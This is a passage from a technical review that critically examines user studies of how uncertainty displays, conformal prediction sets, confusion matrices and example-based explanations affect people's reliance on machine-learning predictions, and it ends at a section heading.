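- a distribution with two peaks, again with a standard deviation of $250, and very little probability at the forecast itself.

The forecast was always the mean of the distribution. People who saw the narrow distribution ended up closest to the forecast, as calibration would produce. But people who saw the wide, skewed or two-peaked distributions ended up at least as close to it as those who saw no distribution. McGrath and colleagues conclude that showing uncertainty is an effective way to persuade people to agree with a model.

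Their evidence for this is weak. The five groups, of about 19 people each, did not differ significantly in how close their final estimates were to the forecast (p = 0.07) or in how far they had moved from their first estimates (p = 0.17). Those tests were for any difference among the five groups, so they don't directly compare people who saw a distribution with people who saw none.

The experiment also can't show that anyone agreed too much with the model, because the flats were hypothetical and had no real rents to compare the answers with. The researchers drew the distributions by hand. They gave a $30 bonus to the three people with the smallest errors, but they measured error against the model's forecast, so the final estimates of a participant who copied every forecast would have counted as perfect.

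Agreement can be reasonable even when the distribution has two peaks. Suppose the bed manager has to guess Monday's number and wants the smallest average error. If she guesses 62, she will be wrong by about 17 beds whichever outcome occurs. If she guesses 45, she will usually be either very close or 34 beds out, and her average error will be about 18. Unless she knows what the neighbouring hospital will do, she does no worse by answering 62. The two peaks matter when she has a different decision to make, such as whether to cancel operations, or when she can telephone the other hospital to find out which peak applies. McGrath and colleagues' task gave participants no decision of that kind.

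The experts, 67 participants who had lived in or around Cambridge, started closer to the model's forecasts than the 28 non-experts (p = 0.03) and revised their estimates less (p = 0.005). Both groups finished about equally close to the forecasts. Because the study treated the forecasts as the truth, this shows only that both groups came to agree with the model, although McGrath and colleagues describe it as non-experts catching up with experts.

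Experience with machine learning had no clear effect on how much people revised their estimates (p = 0.09). People who had used it a few times revised most, those with little or no understanding revised least, and those who had used it often fell in between. Only 13 people were in the least experienced group. Designers would need to know whether ML practitioners responded more sensibly than others to a wide or two-peaked distribution, but the analysis compares only overall revisions.

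#### Small gains in accuracy

*Using AI Uncertainty Quantification to Improve Human Decision-Making* (Marusich, Bakdash and colleagues, 2023) measured how accurately people made decisions. Its 445 online participants answered yes-or-no questions about people in three public datasets covering income, credit risk and school results. One group answered without the model's help, another saw its prediction, and a third saw both the prediction and a display of its uncertainty. Each participant made 40 decisions and learned after each one whether it was right.

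Seeing the prediction greatly improved participants' accuracy, and also seeing the uncertainty improved it slightly more, though this further gain was barely significant (p = 0.049). Participants' confidence also tracked their accuracy more closely when they saw the uncertainty, and they took no longer to decide.

In a second experiment, with 600 people, Marusich and colleagues compared a single probability with a range or distribution of probabilities, and a needle with a dotplot. They had expected the dotplot of a distribution to work best. Neither comparison showed a detectable difference in accuracy (p = 0.60 and p = 0.69).

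This result provides little evidence about dotplots of quantities such as free beds, because Marusich and colleagues' questions had only two possible answers, so one probability already described the outcome. The extra dots showed how much that probability varied when the researchers ran the model on 100 copies of each case, with small random changes to the person's data. Participants who saw a cluster of dots around 70% had nearly the same information for the decision as those who saw only the 70% figure.

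Persuasion could also explain the gain in accuracy. The model was right on 76% to 88% of the selected cases, depending on the dataset. Only 2 of the 150 people who saw predictions alone were more accurate than the model, compared with 7 of the 148 who also saw uncertainty and 34 of the 600 in the second experiment. For nearly everyone else, any display that increased agreement with the model would tend to increase accuracy, even if they ignored the information in it. The closer match between confidence and accuracy is better evidence that people took in the uncertainty.

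### When the displayed uncertainty is wrong

In Zhao and colleagues' experiment, low uncertainty coincided with accurate forecasts. They warn that the same response from users could be harmful with a different model. Suppose the hospital's model gives a standard deviation of 8 beds, but its errors actually have a standard deviation of 16. The true chance of having fewer than 50 free beds is then 23%, and the dotplot should have five dots below 50 instead of one. A manager who cancels operations whenever the chance exceeds 10% will wrongly go ahead with them because she read the chart correctly, and a clearer chart would make this mistake more likely.

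Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025) explain in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* that, for decisions with limited gains and losses, the expected calibration error sets an upper limit on what people lose, on average, by acting as if a model's probabilities were correct. The limit is loose, so the actual loss may be much smaller. It also applies only if the error measured in testing still holds when people use the model.

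Marusich and colleagues took particular care to check whether their predicted probabilities were reliable, but their check doesn't fully establish that they were. They used the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. A prediction of 0.8 scores 0.04 if the answer is yes and 0.64 if it is no. They found that scores below about 0.25 almost always belonged to correct predictions and higher scores to wrong ones. That is nearly true by definition, because a probability on the correct side of 0.5 scores below 0.25. Their chart therefore doesn't show that predictions with a probability of 0.8 come true 80% of the time. They also used the true answers to choose their method, and they stress that it is not meant for a deployed tool.

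#### Whether users notice

People can notice poor calibration when they can check the answers themselves. In *Exploring User Evaluations of Machine Learning Models*, Meyers, Murry and colleagues (2025) analysed the written comments of 130 online workers who had supervised a model sorting photographs of cats and dogs. In each of ten rounds, participants had 15 seconds to correct the labels on 15 photographs, about three of which were mislabelled. They started with a $10 bonus and lost 25 cents for each photograph left misclassified.

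A green border meant the model's confidence was at least 80%, and a yellow border meant it was lower. Meyers and colleagues call these borders confidence intervals, but the borders show no range and are an ordinal symbol with two levels. Some participants had a calibrated model, whose mistakes tended to have yellow borders. The others had a model that was highly confident whether it was right or wrong.

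Participants with the calibrated model wrote that it was accurate when confident several times as often as those with the uncalibrated model. One estimated that predictions marked green were right and those marked yellow were wrong about 95% of the time. They also mentioned trust more often and were more likely to describe using the borders to find mistakes. Participants with the uncalibrated model more often wrote that they had checked every photograph. Each group's response suited its model, which suggests that people can learn how reliable a confidence display is.

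However, the conditions were favourable because people can easily tell a cat from a dog, and participants saw their results after each round. A nurse, by contrast, can't see from a patient's record whether a green border is justified. Meyers and colleagues also compared how often comments appeared without testing whether the differences were larger than chance, and one answer could count towards several themes.

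When people can't check a model's predictions, they may favour a model that appears certain. In *Uncertainty Awareness and Trust in Explainable AI*, Newen, Bodemer and colleagues (2025) studied 196 people who judged models that read handwritten digits. One hundred of them saw two models with the same stated accuracy. Each model came with a global display, a map of the whole dataset in which colours marked the images as certain or uncertain. Beside each map were a few labelled example images, which are local displays because each concerns a single prediction.

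Participants rated the model with fewer uncertain points as more trustworthy, by 0.6 points on a six-point scale. Newen and colleagues take this as a sign that the display supports trust calibration. But that model also had more sensible examples, since it marked badly written digits as uncertain while the other marked clear ones. When asked what they had relied on, 36 people named the number of certain or uncertain points and 29 named the examples. The examples do provide a small check on the model, but people who judge by the number of uncertain points would favour any overconfident model over a well-calibrated one of equal accuracy.

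The 96 people who saw only accuracy figures were as satisfied with the explanation as those who saw the maps, and trusted it about as much. The map's background colours, which showed estimated uncertainty in regions without data, confused some participants. These colours might have helped people notice edge cases, but they were among the hardest parts of the display to understand.

### Prediction sets

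When a model has to choose among many labels, a tool can show a set of possible answers instead of a single one. A method called conformal prediction builds these sets so that they contain the right answer with a chosen frequency, even if the model's own probabilities are badly calibrated. Hullman and colleagues explain the usual procedure, which works like this for a model that predicts why a patient will return to hospital:

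1. Take 99 past patients whom the model did not see in training and whose reasons for returning are known.
2. For each, subtract the probability the model gave to the true reason from 1. A high result means that the model gave the true reason a low probability.
3. Sort the 99 results. For sets that should be right 90% of the time, take the one in position 0.9 × (99 + 1) = 90. Suppose it is 0.85.
4. For a new patient, include every reason with a probability of at least 1 − 0.85 = 0.15.

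If the model gives heart failure a probability of 0.55, pneumonia 0.25, kidney disease 0.12 and a fall 0.08, the set contains heart failure and pneumonia. It would contain only one reason if that reason had a probability of 0.93, and all four if each were near 0.25. The size of the set is therefore a rough sign of uncertainty.

The 90% guarantee holds because, if the new patient is like the 99 earlier ones, the new patient's result is equally likely to take any of the 100 positions when all the results are ranked. It therefore has at least a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90. The argument fails if new patients differ from the earlier ones, for example because the hospital has started admitting children.

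Hullman and colleagues warn that the 90% is an average over patients, not the chance that one particular set is right. People misread confidence intervals in the same way. If sets contain the true reason for 855 of 900 common cases but only 45 of 100 rare ones, overall coverage is 90%, but a patient with a rare condition has a 45% chance of getting a set that includes it. Some applied papers make this mistake when they describe the sets as personalised measures of uncertainty.

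#### What to do with a set

A prediction set does not show which of its members is most likely. A doctor who sees "melanoma, psoriasis" can't tell whether the odds are even or fifty to one. Hullman and colleagues found no single best way for her to use the set. She might form her own opinion and check that the set includes it, consider only the answers in the set, or prepare for the worst of them. Preparing for the worst is the best policy for someone who knows only the set and its coverage and wants to limit the damage in bad cases. The doctor would then refer the patient to a specialist even if psoriasis is far more likely.

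More recent theory builds on this approach. *Optimal Decision-Making Based on Prediction Sets* (2026) looks for the action with the lowest expected loss under the least favourable distribution that fits the set's coverage. Its ideal policy assumes that coverage holds for every kind of case, but in practice sets usually guarantee it only on average. *Prediction Sets for Counterfactual Decisions* (2026) considers choices in which each action, such as a treatment, has its own set of likely outcomes, and examines when choosing the action with the best worst-case outcome is justified. Both results concern which action to choose given the sets, so they do not describe what a busy doctor will do.

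How much a prediction set helps also depends on the user's skill. *Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification* (2025) simulates two extremes: an expert who always recognises the right answer if the set contains it, and a person who picks from the set at random. If 90% of the sets contained the right answer and every set had three answers, the expert would be right 90% of the time and the guesser 30%. Larger sets contain the right answer more often, which helps the expert, but they make the guesser less likely to pick it.

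#### Experiments with prediction sets

In *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling*, Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2024) asked 600 online participants to label 16 photographs each, choosing from 1,000 labels. Participants saw no predictions, the model's top prediction, its top ten, or a prediction set. Only the top prediction and the top ten came with confidence scores. Twelve of each person's photographs had artificial blur, snow or frost, which made them unlike the model's training data.

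Overall, people were right 41% of the time without predictions and 63% to 66% with any of the three displays. Which display helped most depended on the kind of image. On hard but undistorted photographs with small sets, averaging eight labels, people with sets were right 74% of the time, compared with 65% for the top ten and 56% for the single prediction. With larger sets, averaging over 50 labels, their accuracy fell to 53%. On easy distorted photographs, all three displays always contained the right label, yet people with sets did worst (80%, compared with 90% for the single prediction). The sets gave them more wrong labels to consider and no confidence scores to help them choose.

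Hard distorted photographs were edge cases on which the model's top predictions were almost always wrong.

| Hard distorted photographs | No predictions | Top prediction | Top ten | Prediction set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sets averaging 30 labels: people were right | 24% | 17% | 36% | 45% |
| The display contained the right label | | 0% | 60% | 90% |
| Sets averaging 91 labels: people were right | 52% | 41% | 30% | 51% |
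| The display contained the right label | | 10% | 20% | 90% |

In the last group of photographs, people who saw the top ten predictions were right 30% of the time, compared with 52% for those who saw no predictions. This is good evidence of over-reliance, because a similar group did better without the predictions. People who saw prediction sets avoided this drop in accuracy but did no better than those who saw no predictions. Each category had only ten photographs, so the sizes of these effects could easily change with a different selection.

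The sets' advantage may also have come from containing the right label more often, rather than from how they express uncertainty. *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (2024) tests this by comparing conformal sets with fixed-size sets that contain the right answer equally often. The conformal sets still helped. At equal coverage, they differ from the fixed-size sets in that their size varies with the difficulty of the case.

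Zhang and colleagues also asked participants what they would pay to keep their display for another 16 photographs. The average answers were between $1.70 and $1.84, about twice the extra bonus participants had earned with the displays. The question was hypothetical and participants had not seen how they would have done without predictions, so this is only weak evidence of overtrust. Still, they valued the top ten slightly more than the prediction sets, although they had earned slightly more with the sets.

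Zhang and colleagues suggest showing no predictions for the hardest distorted photographs. *Should I stay or should I show?* (2026) takes a similar approach, training a policy to decide which information to disclose, including prediction sets for images. In its user study, the policy helped more when people followed the advice, and their stated trust broadly matched how often they followed it. Such a policy must still identify when a model's advice will do harm, and the model's confidence may be an unreliable signal of this in edge cases.

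## Studies of displays that expose edge cases and patterns of error

A model's confidence may be unreliable in edge cases. Some tools therefore show users where the model has made errors before or which past cases resemble the new one, neither of which an overall accuracy figure shows.

### What an average hides

The readmission model in the opening example was right about 920 of its 1,000 test patients. Suppose 900 of them are under 80 and the model is right about 850 of these. It is then right about only 70 of the 100 older patients. The older group is so small that the model would still be 85% accurate overall if it were wrong about every patient in it.

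| | Under 80 | 80 or over |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 900 | 100 |
| Model's accuracy | 94.4% | 70% |
| Accuracy of predicting that nobody returns | 93.3% | 60% |
| Returned, flagged | 38 | 12 |
| Returned, not flagged | 22 | 28 |
| Did not return, flagged | 28 | 2 |
| Did not return, not flagged | 812 | 58 |

The top three rows form a subgroup table, from which the planner would learn that the model is less accurate for older patients. She would also learn that their outcomes are harder to predict, since the model beats the baseline by ten points for them and by only one point for younger patients.

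The bottom four rows show a confusion matrix for each group, which counts every combination of prediction and outcome. Almost all the errors among older patients are missed readmissions. When the model flags an older patient, it is right 12 times out of 14 (86%), compared with 38 out of 66 (58%) for younger patients. A planner who saw only "70% accurate" might discount the red dots on older patients, although those are the more reliable ones. She should worry about the older patients without a red dot, because a third of them are readmitted.

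A plot of individual errors could help explain the misses by distinguishing causes that would produce the same counts in the table. It could place each patient by age and predicted probability and highlight the 28 older patients the model missed. If most of them have probabilities between 0.4 and 0.5, a lower cut-off would catch those patients. If most have probabilities below 0.1 and come from the same ward, the model probably lacks some information about that ward's patients.

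A model can also look inaccurate on a small group by chance. If the model were 92% accurate for everyone and the planner split the 1,000 patients into 20 groups of 50, there would be about a 60% chance that accuracy was 84% or less in at least one group.

### Confusion matrices for lay users

A confusion matrix can correct people's trust only if they can read it. In *Designing Alternative Representations of Confusion Matrices to Support Non-Expert Public Understanding*, Shen, Jin and colleagues (2020) interviewed seven people and surveyed 102 about a standard matrix for an algorithm that predicts whether defendants will re-offend. Of those surveyed, 98% had trouble with terms such as "false positive". About half didn't know which direction to read the table, and 45% confused a category with part of it, for example by treating everyone labelled "positive" as a "true positive".

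The researchers then showed each of 483 online workers one of five displays and asked them 11 questions about the algorithm's results for two groups of defendants. Four of the displays replaced the technical terms with labels such as "high risk" and "re-offended".

| Display | Average correct answers out of 11 |
|---|---|
| Standard matrix with technical terms | 6.65 |
| Matrix with plain labels | 8.18 |
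| Tree diagram with plain labels | 8.20 |
| Bar chart with plain labels | 8.57 |
| Flow chart with plain labels | 8.91 |

Plain labels clearly helped. The flow chart did significantly better than the relabelled matrix, but the difference would no longer be statistically significant after a standard correction for comparing three charts with that matrix.

The labels mostly helped people find numbers and make predictions about a new defendant. They did not significantly improve answers to questions about comparing the groups or working out percentages. Those questions matter for trust because two of the percentages are easy to confuse. The hospital model flags only 3.3% of the patients who don't return, but three in eight of its flags are false alarms. Someone who mistakes the first figure for the second will think few of its flags are false alarms.

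*Supporting End-User Understanding of Classification Errors (extended version)* (2018) had already found that the main difficulty was confusing actual with predicted classes. It compared a simpler display against confusion matrices and another expert chart, using participants with three levels of expertise.

### Warning users about weak subgroups

A tool can also turn the subgroup table into a short note beside the prediction. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (Cabrera, Perer and Hong, 2023) tested such notes with 225 online workers and included 209 of them in the analysis. Participants judged whether hotel reviews were genuine, classified satellite images or identified birds. They worked alone, with a model's predictions, or with both predictions and notes.

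Each person saw 30 cases. The researchers chose the predictions so that the model was right on 19 of 20 ordinary cases but only 3 of 10 cases from two weak subgroups, such as two similar kinds of woodpecker. Everyone who saw predictions read that the model was 90% accurate. The notes appeared only on cases from the weak subgroups and gave the model's accuracy for that type of case, for example 20%.

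The woodpecker results are the best evidence that a note can reduce over-reliance. On one woodpecker subgroup, people who saw only the model's predictions did significantly worse than people working alone, but people who also saw the notes did not do significantly worse. Participants could evidently tell the birds apart, but those who saw only the predictions deferred to the model.

The notes did not help with the weak subgroups of hotel reviews, although they should have been easy to use. There were only two possible answers and the model was right 20% of the time, so participants could have been right 80% of the time by choosing the opposite of its answer. Cabrera and colleagues suspect that participants didn't know what to do once they learned that the model was probably wrong.

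People who saw predictions with notes were more accurate overall than people working alone on reviews and birds, but not on satellite images, where people were already about 90% accurate. They were not significantly more accurate overall than people who saw predictions without notes in any of the three tasks. Cabrera and colleagues also conclude that the notes made people rely on the model more in ordinary cases. This would be sensible, since a missing note suggests that the model has no known weakness there. But the evidence for this effect is weak, because predictions raised accuracy on ordinary reviews by about 14 percentage points without notes and 21 with them, each give or take about 10 points.

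Ratings of trust did not differ significantly between people with and without notes.

### Comparing a heartbeat with its neighbours

Notes like these require someone to find the weak subgroups in advance. A nearest-neighbour display instead shows past cases similar to the current one. *Intuitively Assessing ML Model Reliability through Example-Based Explanations and Editing Model Inputs* (Suresh, Lewis and colleagues, 2022; first version 2021) describes such a display for a model that sorts single heartbeats from an electrocardiogram into four classes.

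The model was 98.3% accurate on 20,284 test heartbeats, but this average also hides local failures.

| Class | Share of heartbeats | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 89.3% | 99.6% |
| Ventricular ectopic (an extra beat from the lower chambers) | 7.1% | 95.7% |
| Supraventricular ectopic (an extra beat from above them) | 2.7% | 70.5% |
| Fusion (a mixture of a normal and a ventricular beat) | 0.8% | 70.4% |

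The display finds and shows the neighbours of a new heartbeat as follows:

1. The model is a neural network, which processes a heartbeat in layers. The software takes the output of the last layer before the prediction, a list of 32 numbers that summarises the heartbeat.
2. It does the same for all 81,123 heartbeats in the training data.
3. It measures the distance between the new list and every stored one, and keeps the 50 closest heartbeats.
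4. It draws these as a row of dots, from most to least similar, coloured by their recorded class. A bar chart counts the classes.
5. The user selects some of the dots, and the software draws those heartbeats on top of one another.

The prediction "normal" has more support if 45 of the 50 neighbours are normal than if only 25 are. Ten fusion beats among the neighbours are more worrying if they are the ten closest. When the overlaid heartbeats almost form a single line that resembles the new heartbeat, the training data probably contained many like it. Widely varying shapes suggest that it contained few, or that the model has learned the wrong features.

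Disagreement can also come from the labels. The doctors saw the beats before and after each heartbeat they labelled, but the model did not, so some nearly identical heartbeats have different classes. The user has to work out which of these explanations applies.

#### Editing the heartbeat

The display also has an editor that can stretch, compress, amplify or dampen all or part of the heartbeat. The model then processes the edited version, and a new row of neighbours appears below the old one, with lines joining the neighbours that are in both rows.

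A doctor can use this to test a guess about the model. If she thinks it classified a beat as supraventricular because the beat is narrow, stretching the beat should add more normal beats to its neighbours. She can also make small changes that shouldn't affect the diagnosis, and be wary if the prediction changes.

Passing such a test shows that the model responds as the user expected, but not that the prediction is right. One participant guessed that the model had called a beat ventricular because it was narrow. The participant stretched the beat, saw normal neighbours appear, and became more confident in the diagnosis. Another participant, however, looked for a broad spike in beats of the same class. If the first participant's criterion was wrong, using the editor made them more confident in a mistake that the model also made.

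#### How doctors used it

Eleven doctors and three final-year medical students thought aloud while using three interfaces. One showed the predicted class, its probability and highlighted parts of the heartbeat that had influenced the model. Another showed the neighbours, and the third combined the neighbours with the editor. Participants used the first two in random order, then the third. Each interface had 12 heartbeats, four of them with wrong predictions.

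| Participants agreed with | Probability and highlights | Neighbours | Neighbours and editor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions | 64% | 70% | 67% |
| Wrong predictions | 73% | 48% | 50% |

Participants who saw probabilities and highlights agreed with wrong predictions at least as often as with right ones. Showing neighbours reduced agreement with wrong predictions but not with right ones, so it did more than make people more cautious overall. The rough 95% interval for the 25-point reduction is about 5 to 45 points, if each person's rates with the two interfaces were unrelated. Adding the editor had no measurable further effect.

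Lower agreement did not always mean a correct diagnosis, because the remaining answers included "not sure". Participants often wanted more information about the patient before committing to an answer. That is a reasonable response to a doubtful prediction, but it would take extra time in a clinic.

The recordings suggest why the probabilities did not help. Seven participants leaned towards the right class, saw the model's wrong prediction, and then found features of the heartbeat to justify it. One began to call a beat abnormal, saw that the model had classified it as normal, and decided that the slope of one wave looked normal after all. Others couldn't work out what the highlighted parts meant.

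When shown neighbours, participants could check the evidence against what they knew. In one case, most of the neighbours were normal, but a doctor noticed that these had a small early wave that the new beat lacked. The supraventricular neighbours lacked it too, so the doctor correctly chose that class. When the neighbours were poor matches, however, participants needed someone to tell them that the training data might contain too few beats of that kind.

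### RETRO scores and VIZ plots

RETRO and VIZ apply a similar idea to predictions of quantities. De Bie, Lucic and Haned (*To Trust or Not to Trust a Regressor*, 2021) developed them for a large retailer that wanted to know which sales forecasts to trust before the actual sales came in.

RETRO first removes the tenth of the training cases on which the model made its largest errors. A new case from a region the model handles badly will then tend to have no close neighbours. The software finds the most similar remaining cases and calculates two distances:

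- d₁ is the average distance from the new case to its neighbours.
- d₂ is the gap between the prediction and the neighbours' average outcome.

The score is R = −(β × d₁ + (1 − β) × d₂), where β, normally 0.5, sets the weight of each distance. Here are three invented patients and their forecast lengths of stay, with all variables rescaled to comparable units.

| Patient | d₁ | d₂ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
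| A | 0.4 | 0.2 | −0.3 |
| B | 2.4 | 0.2 | −1.3 |
| C | 0.4 | 2.2 | −1.3 |

Patient A resembles past patients and has a forecast close to their outcomes. Patients B and C have the same low score, B because no one in the training data is similar, and C because the forecast is far from the outcomes of similar past patients. Software can rescale the scores to run from 0 to 1, but a single number can't show which reason applies.

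The VIZ plot can show whether a case differs from its neighbours in its characteristics or only in its outcome. It has a vertical axis for each variable and one for the outcome, and draws each case as a line across them, with the new case in red and its neighbours in blue. For B, the red line would diverge from the blue lines on some of the patient's characteristics, and for C only at the outcome. The plot may also suggest whether a prediction is too high or too low. In one example, a new shop was much larger and spent more on advertising than its neighbours, yet its forecast sales were similar to theirs, so the forecast was probably too low.

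The score does not reflect how much the neighbours' outcomes vary, because it uses only their average. If five similar patients stayed 2, 3, 4, 25 and 26 days, their average is 12, and a forecast of 12 days has a d₂ of zero. The VIZ plot would show this spread, as would a good predictive distribution.

de Bie and colleagues tested RETRO on 13 datasets with nine models each. Lower scores went with larger errors in all 117 combinations, with an average correlation of −0.56. The strength varied from almost nothing to nearly perfect, and the researchers had deliberately caused most of the errors, for example by distorting the test data or using models that were too simple. The score may do less well with the errors of a carefully built model.

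Forty-one of the company's data scientists and analysts then viewed VIZ plots. In three questions, they had to choose the more trustworthy prediction from two plots shown without their scores, and 93% to 98% chose correctly. In three others, they had to explain why a prediction was or wasn't trustworthy, and 68% to 83% gave the expected reason.

Answers counted as "correct" if they agreed with the RETRO score, regardless of the size of the actual error. The test shows that trained people can read the plots, but participants didn't have to use a forecast. In a questionnaire, 88% agreed that the plot let them judge when to trust a prediction, and 63% agreed that it showed how accurate the prediction was, which it can't do. De Bie and colleagues warn that users may misplace their trust if they mistake the score for a measure of correctness.

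### Looking for patterns without the right answers

Two recent tools rely on users to spot suspicious patterns in a model's output or explanations. *IKIWISI* (Islam, Reza and colleagues, 2025) describes a grid for models that recognise objects in video. Each row is an object and each column is a moment in the video. A cell is green if the model reports the object and red if it doesn't. Users can add "spy objects" that they know are absent, to see whether the model reports them.

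Fifteen people, seven of them AI experts, each made 25 ratings of five models, without knowing which was which. They gave the lowest ratings to a model that guessed at random and the highest to one that displayed the correct answers. For the three real models, ratings closely followed performance, though three models are too few to establish a general relationship.

Participants looked at only some of the cells. A checkerboard of red and green almost always lowered their trust, reasonably, since objects don't appear and vanish every moment. Rows of a single colour made a good impression before anyone checked them, and participants often looked at only the first cell or two. If an isolated cell of a different colour turned out to be correct, their confidence rose sharply. These habits work well against random errors but can miss consistent ones, because a model that reports a lamp post in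 every frame of a video without one would produce a reassuring green row.

*XALIGN* (Kathirgamanathan, Andrienko and colleagues, 2026) compares explanations instead of predictions. The tool extracts if-then rules from a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees. It displays these rules beside each variable's effect on the predictions, as estimated by LIME and two versions of SHAP. Colours show the estimated effect of each range of values, and squares show how many rules use that range. In a credit-risk model, for example, the three estimates agreed about the effect of applicants' other instalment plans, but the rules suggested the opposite effect.

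Two visualization experts and a meteorological data expert tried XALIGN on weather data. All three said it would help them avoid trusting a model too much, but only one agreed that they understood why the model had made a prediction. The meteorological expert had more trouble than the others connecting the rules with the estimated effects. This is too little evidence to say whether XALIGN reduces overtrust, since the participants made no decisions that could have revealed whether they trusted the model too much.

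Disagreement between explanations is also different from an error in the prediction. Kathirgamanathan and colleagues point out that explanations can agree about a model that is wrong or unfair. The two versions of SHAP estimate the same mathematical quantity, so agreement between them is weak confirmation. The number of rules can also mislead, because each rule counts equally whether it affects very few cases or many.

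### Selected failures and familiar neighbours

Of the studies of these displays, only those of the subgroup notes and the heartbeat neighbours provide evidence about whether people accept wrong predictions. The studies of confusion matrices and VIZ plots measured comprehension and opinions, the grid study collected ratings of whole models, and the XALIGN study recorded three experts' views. All 12 students who tested Dilawer and Humayoun's charts rated them 4 or 5 out of 5 for finding classification problems, but that study also measured only chart reading and opinions.

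Displays of errors can make a good model look bad, so studies need to test how users behave when they see them. The hospital model made 80 errors in 1,000 predictions, which is enough to fill a screen with mistakes. In their guidelines, Suh and colleagues recommend showing where a model fails, but a user who takes those failures for a typical sample will trust the model too little.

He, Bharos and Gadiraju (2024), in *To Err Is AI!*, looked for this effect among 234 online workers who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine. The workers judged two sets of ten reviews, with advice from an AI that was correct for eight of every ten. Between the sets, three of the four groups did a debugging exercise with eight more reviews, for which the AI was correct only half the time. They corrected the AI's explanations and learned whether its advice was right.

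After the exercise, participants switched to the AI's answer in 28% of disagreements, down from 34%, and their accuracy fell from 67% to 63%. Switching fell most, from 39% to 29%, when the exercise began with the AI's mistakes, and He and colleagues suggest that seeing its weaknesses early put people off. However, the changes did not differ significantly between the four groups, including one that saw the same eight reviews without feedback, so tiredness or chance could explain them. Participants had also underestimated the AI from the start. They thought it had judged 5.8 of the first ten reviews correctly, and this estimate barely changed.

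In an experiment reported in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026), people who saw more errors used the AI less, but whether the errors were on easy or hard tasks made no significant difference to their reliance. If users respond mainly to the number of errors they see, a display of edge cases may reduce their reliance on the model even where it works well. Designers could reduce this risk by stating how they chose the examples and showing a random sample beside them.

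Familiar neighbours carry the opposite risk of making a wrong prediction look sound. The heartbeat display finds cases the model treats as similar, so they may differ from the patient in ways the model doesn't capture. Suppose the readmission model has no information about who lives alone. For a 71-year-old who does, it might find 50 patients with the same diagnosis and similar blood results, 46 of whom stayed well. A nurse would recognise these patients and see that they support the prediction, but most of them may have had someone at home to help.

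The heartbeat display would also find 50 neighbours for a patient unlike anyone in the training data. It shows the order of the neighbours but not how far away they are, because Suresh and colleagues thought the distances would mean nothing to doctors. RETRO's d₁ measures this distance, so adding it to the display might warn users when even the closest neighbours are distant.

None of these studies directly tested whether misleading neighbours increase over-reliance. The closest evidence is that participants in the heartbeat study rarely used the editor when the neighbours were consistent, because they saw no need to check the model's reasoning. They still accepted about half of the model's wrong predictions. Showing users details that the model lacks, as Yang and colleagues' leaf photographs did, may be a safeguard. A direct test would compare how often people accept wrong predictions with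 and without seeing the neighbours, using only cases where the neighbours all agree.

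## Evidence from realistic use: over-reliance, under-use and change over time

Most of the experiments in earlier sections showed participants one prediction at a time and required an answer to each. People who use a visual analytics tool at work can also look at another part of the data, check a prediction against the records, or stop using the tool. Studies that allow some of these choices have found that people both accept bad advice and ignore good advice.

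### Suggestions on a map

*Guided Data Discovery in Interactive Visualizations via Active Search* (Monadjemi, Ha and colleagues, 2020; final version 2022) reports an experiment in which online workers were asked to help trace an epidemic in a fictional city. A map showed 3,000 social media posts as dots, and about a third of the posts mentioned symptoms. Participants read a post by hovering over its dot and had ten minutes to bookmark as many relevant posts as they could. Of the 123 people in the analysis, 74 worked alone and 49 received ten suggestions at a time, shown as orange dots and updated after every bookmark.

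The tool learned from each user's bookmarks, which it treated as examples of relevant posts. It used similarities in wording to estimate how likely every other post was to be relevant, and suggested those with the highest estimates. Its accuracy therefore depended partly on the user, and people who bookmarked more accurately tended to get better suggestions.

On average, 79% of the suggestions were relevant, more than twice the rate on the map as a whole. Yet nine of the 49 people (18%, with a 95% interval of about 10% to 31%) bookmarked none of them, and for about 24% of the group, suggestions made up less than a tenth of their bookmarks. The nine had no obvious reason to ignore the suggestions, since 82% of the ones they received were relevant. They rated their trust in the suggestions at 3.3 out of 5, compared with 4.2 for everyone else who received them. Low trust may have led them to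 ignore the suggestions, or they may have given a middling rating because they had hardly looked at them.

The nine people who ignored the suggestions would probably have found more relevant posts by using them. People who used suggestions found 73 relevant posts on average, and people who worked alone found 54. This comparison excludes the nine, which could overstate the tool's benefit, but Monadjemi and colleagues report that including them doesn't change the conclusions.

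In *Guided By AI*, Ha, Monadjemi and Ottley (2024) ran a larger version of the task, partly to find out why some people had made so little use of the suggestions. They analysed data from 392 people, 307 of whom received suggestions. Each suggestion appeared as a plain dot, a confidence score, the keyword that had most influenced the model, or a keyword with a score. They also varied how hard it was to find relevant posts.

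| | Easy map | Hard map |
|---|---|---|
| Posts about illness | 36% | 9% |
| Sets of suggestions that users acted on | 50% | 57% |
| Accepted suggestions that were irrelevant | 1.5% | 3.0% |

People used the suggestions slightly more on the hard map (p = 0.039), even though the suggestions were less accurate there. This is sensible if only one post in 11 is relevant, because searching unaided is slow and even a mediocre suggestion saves time. People on the hard map also reported slightly less trust, so reliance and trust moved in opposite directions. Ottley's *Balancing Trust and Over-Reliance in Visual Analytics* presents this as one of the main lessons of the experiment.

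Confidence scores and keywords had no significant effect on how often people used the suggestions, how much they trusted them, or how many irrelevant ones they accepted. Ha and colleagues suspect that trust was already too high to rise much, since 71% of participants agreed that they trusted the system. Another likely reason is that anyone could read a post in a few seconds and see whether it mentioned a fever, so a score of 87% added little information.

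The researchers conclude that people over-relied on the suggestions when the task was hard, but their measure doesn't quite establish this. They measured the share of accepted suggestions that were irrelevant, which rises when the suggestions get worse, even if users are just as careful. Suppose people accept half of all relevant suggestions and one in 50 irrelevant ones. If 80% of the suggestions are relevant, about 1% of accepted suggestions will be irrelevant. If 60% are relevant, the figure is 2.6%. The analysis also leaves out 16 people who tagged no relevant posts. They may have misunderstood the task, but anyone who blindly accepted bad suggestions would have been among them.

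Even so, people accepted few irrelevant posts on either map, whereas participants in the experiment by Suresh and colleagues followed most of the wrong recommendations they saw. The two measures have different denominators, so the results aren't directly comparable. The tasks also differed in how easily people could check the advice. Map users could check it by reading the post, an option a nurse doesn't have with a readmission forecast.

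### Abandoning a model after seeing it err

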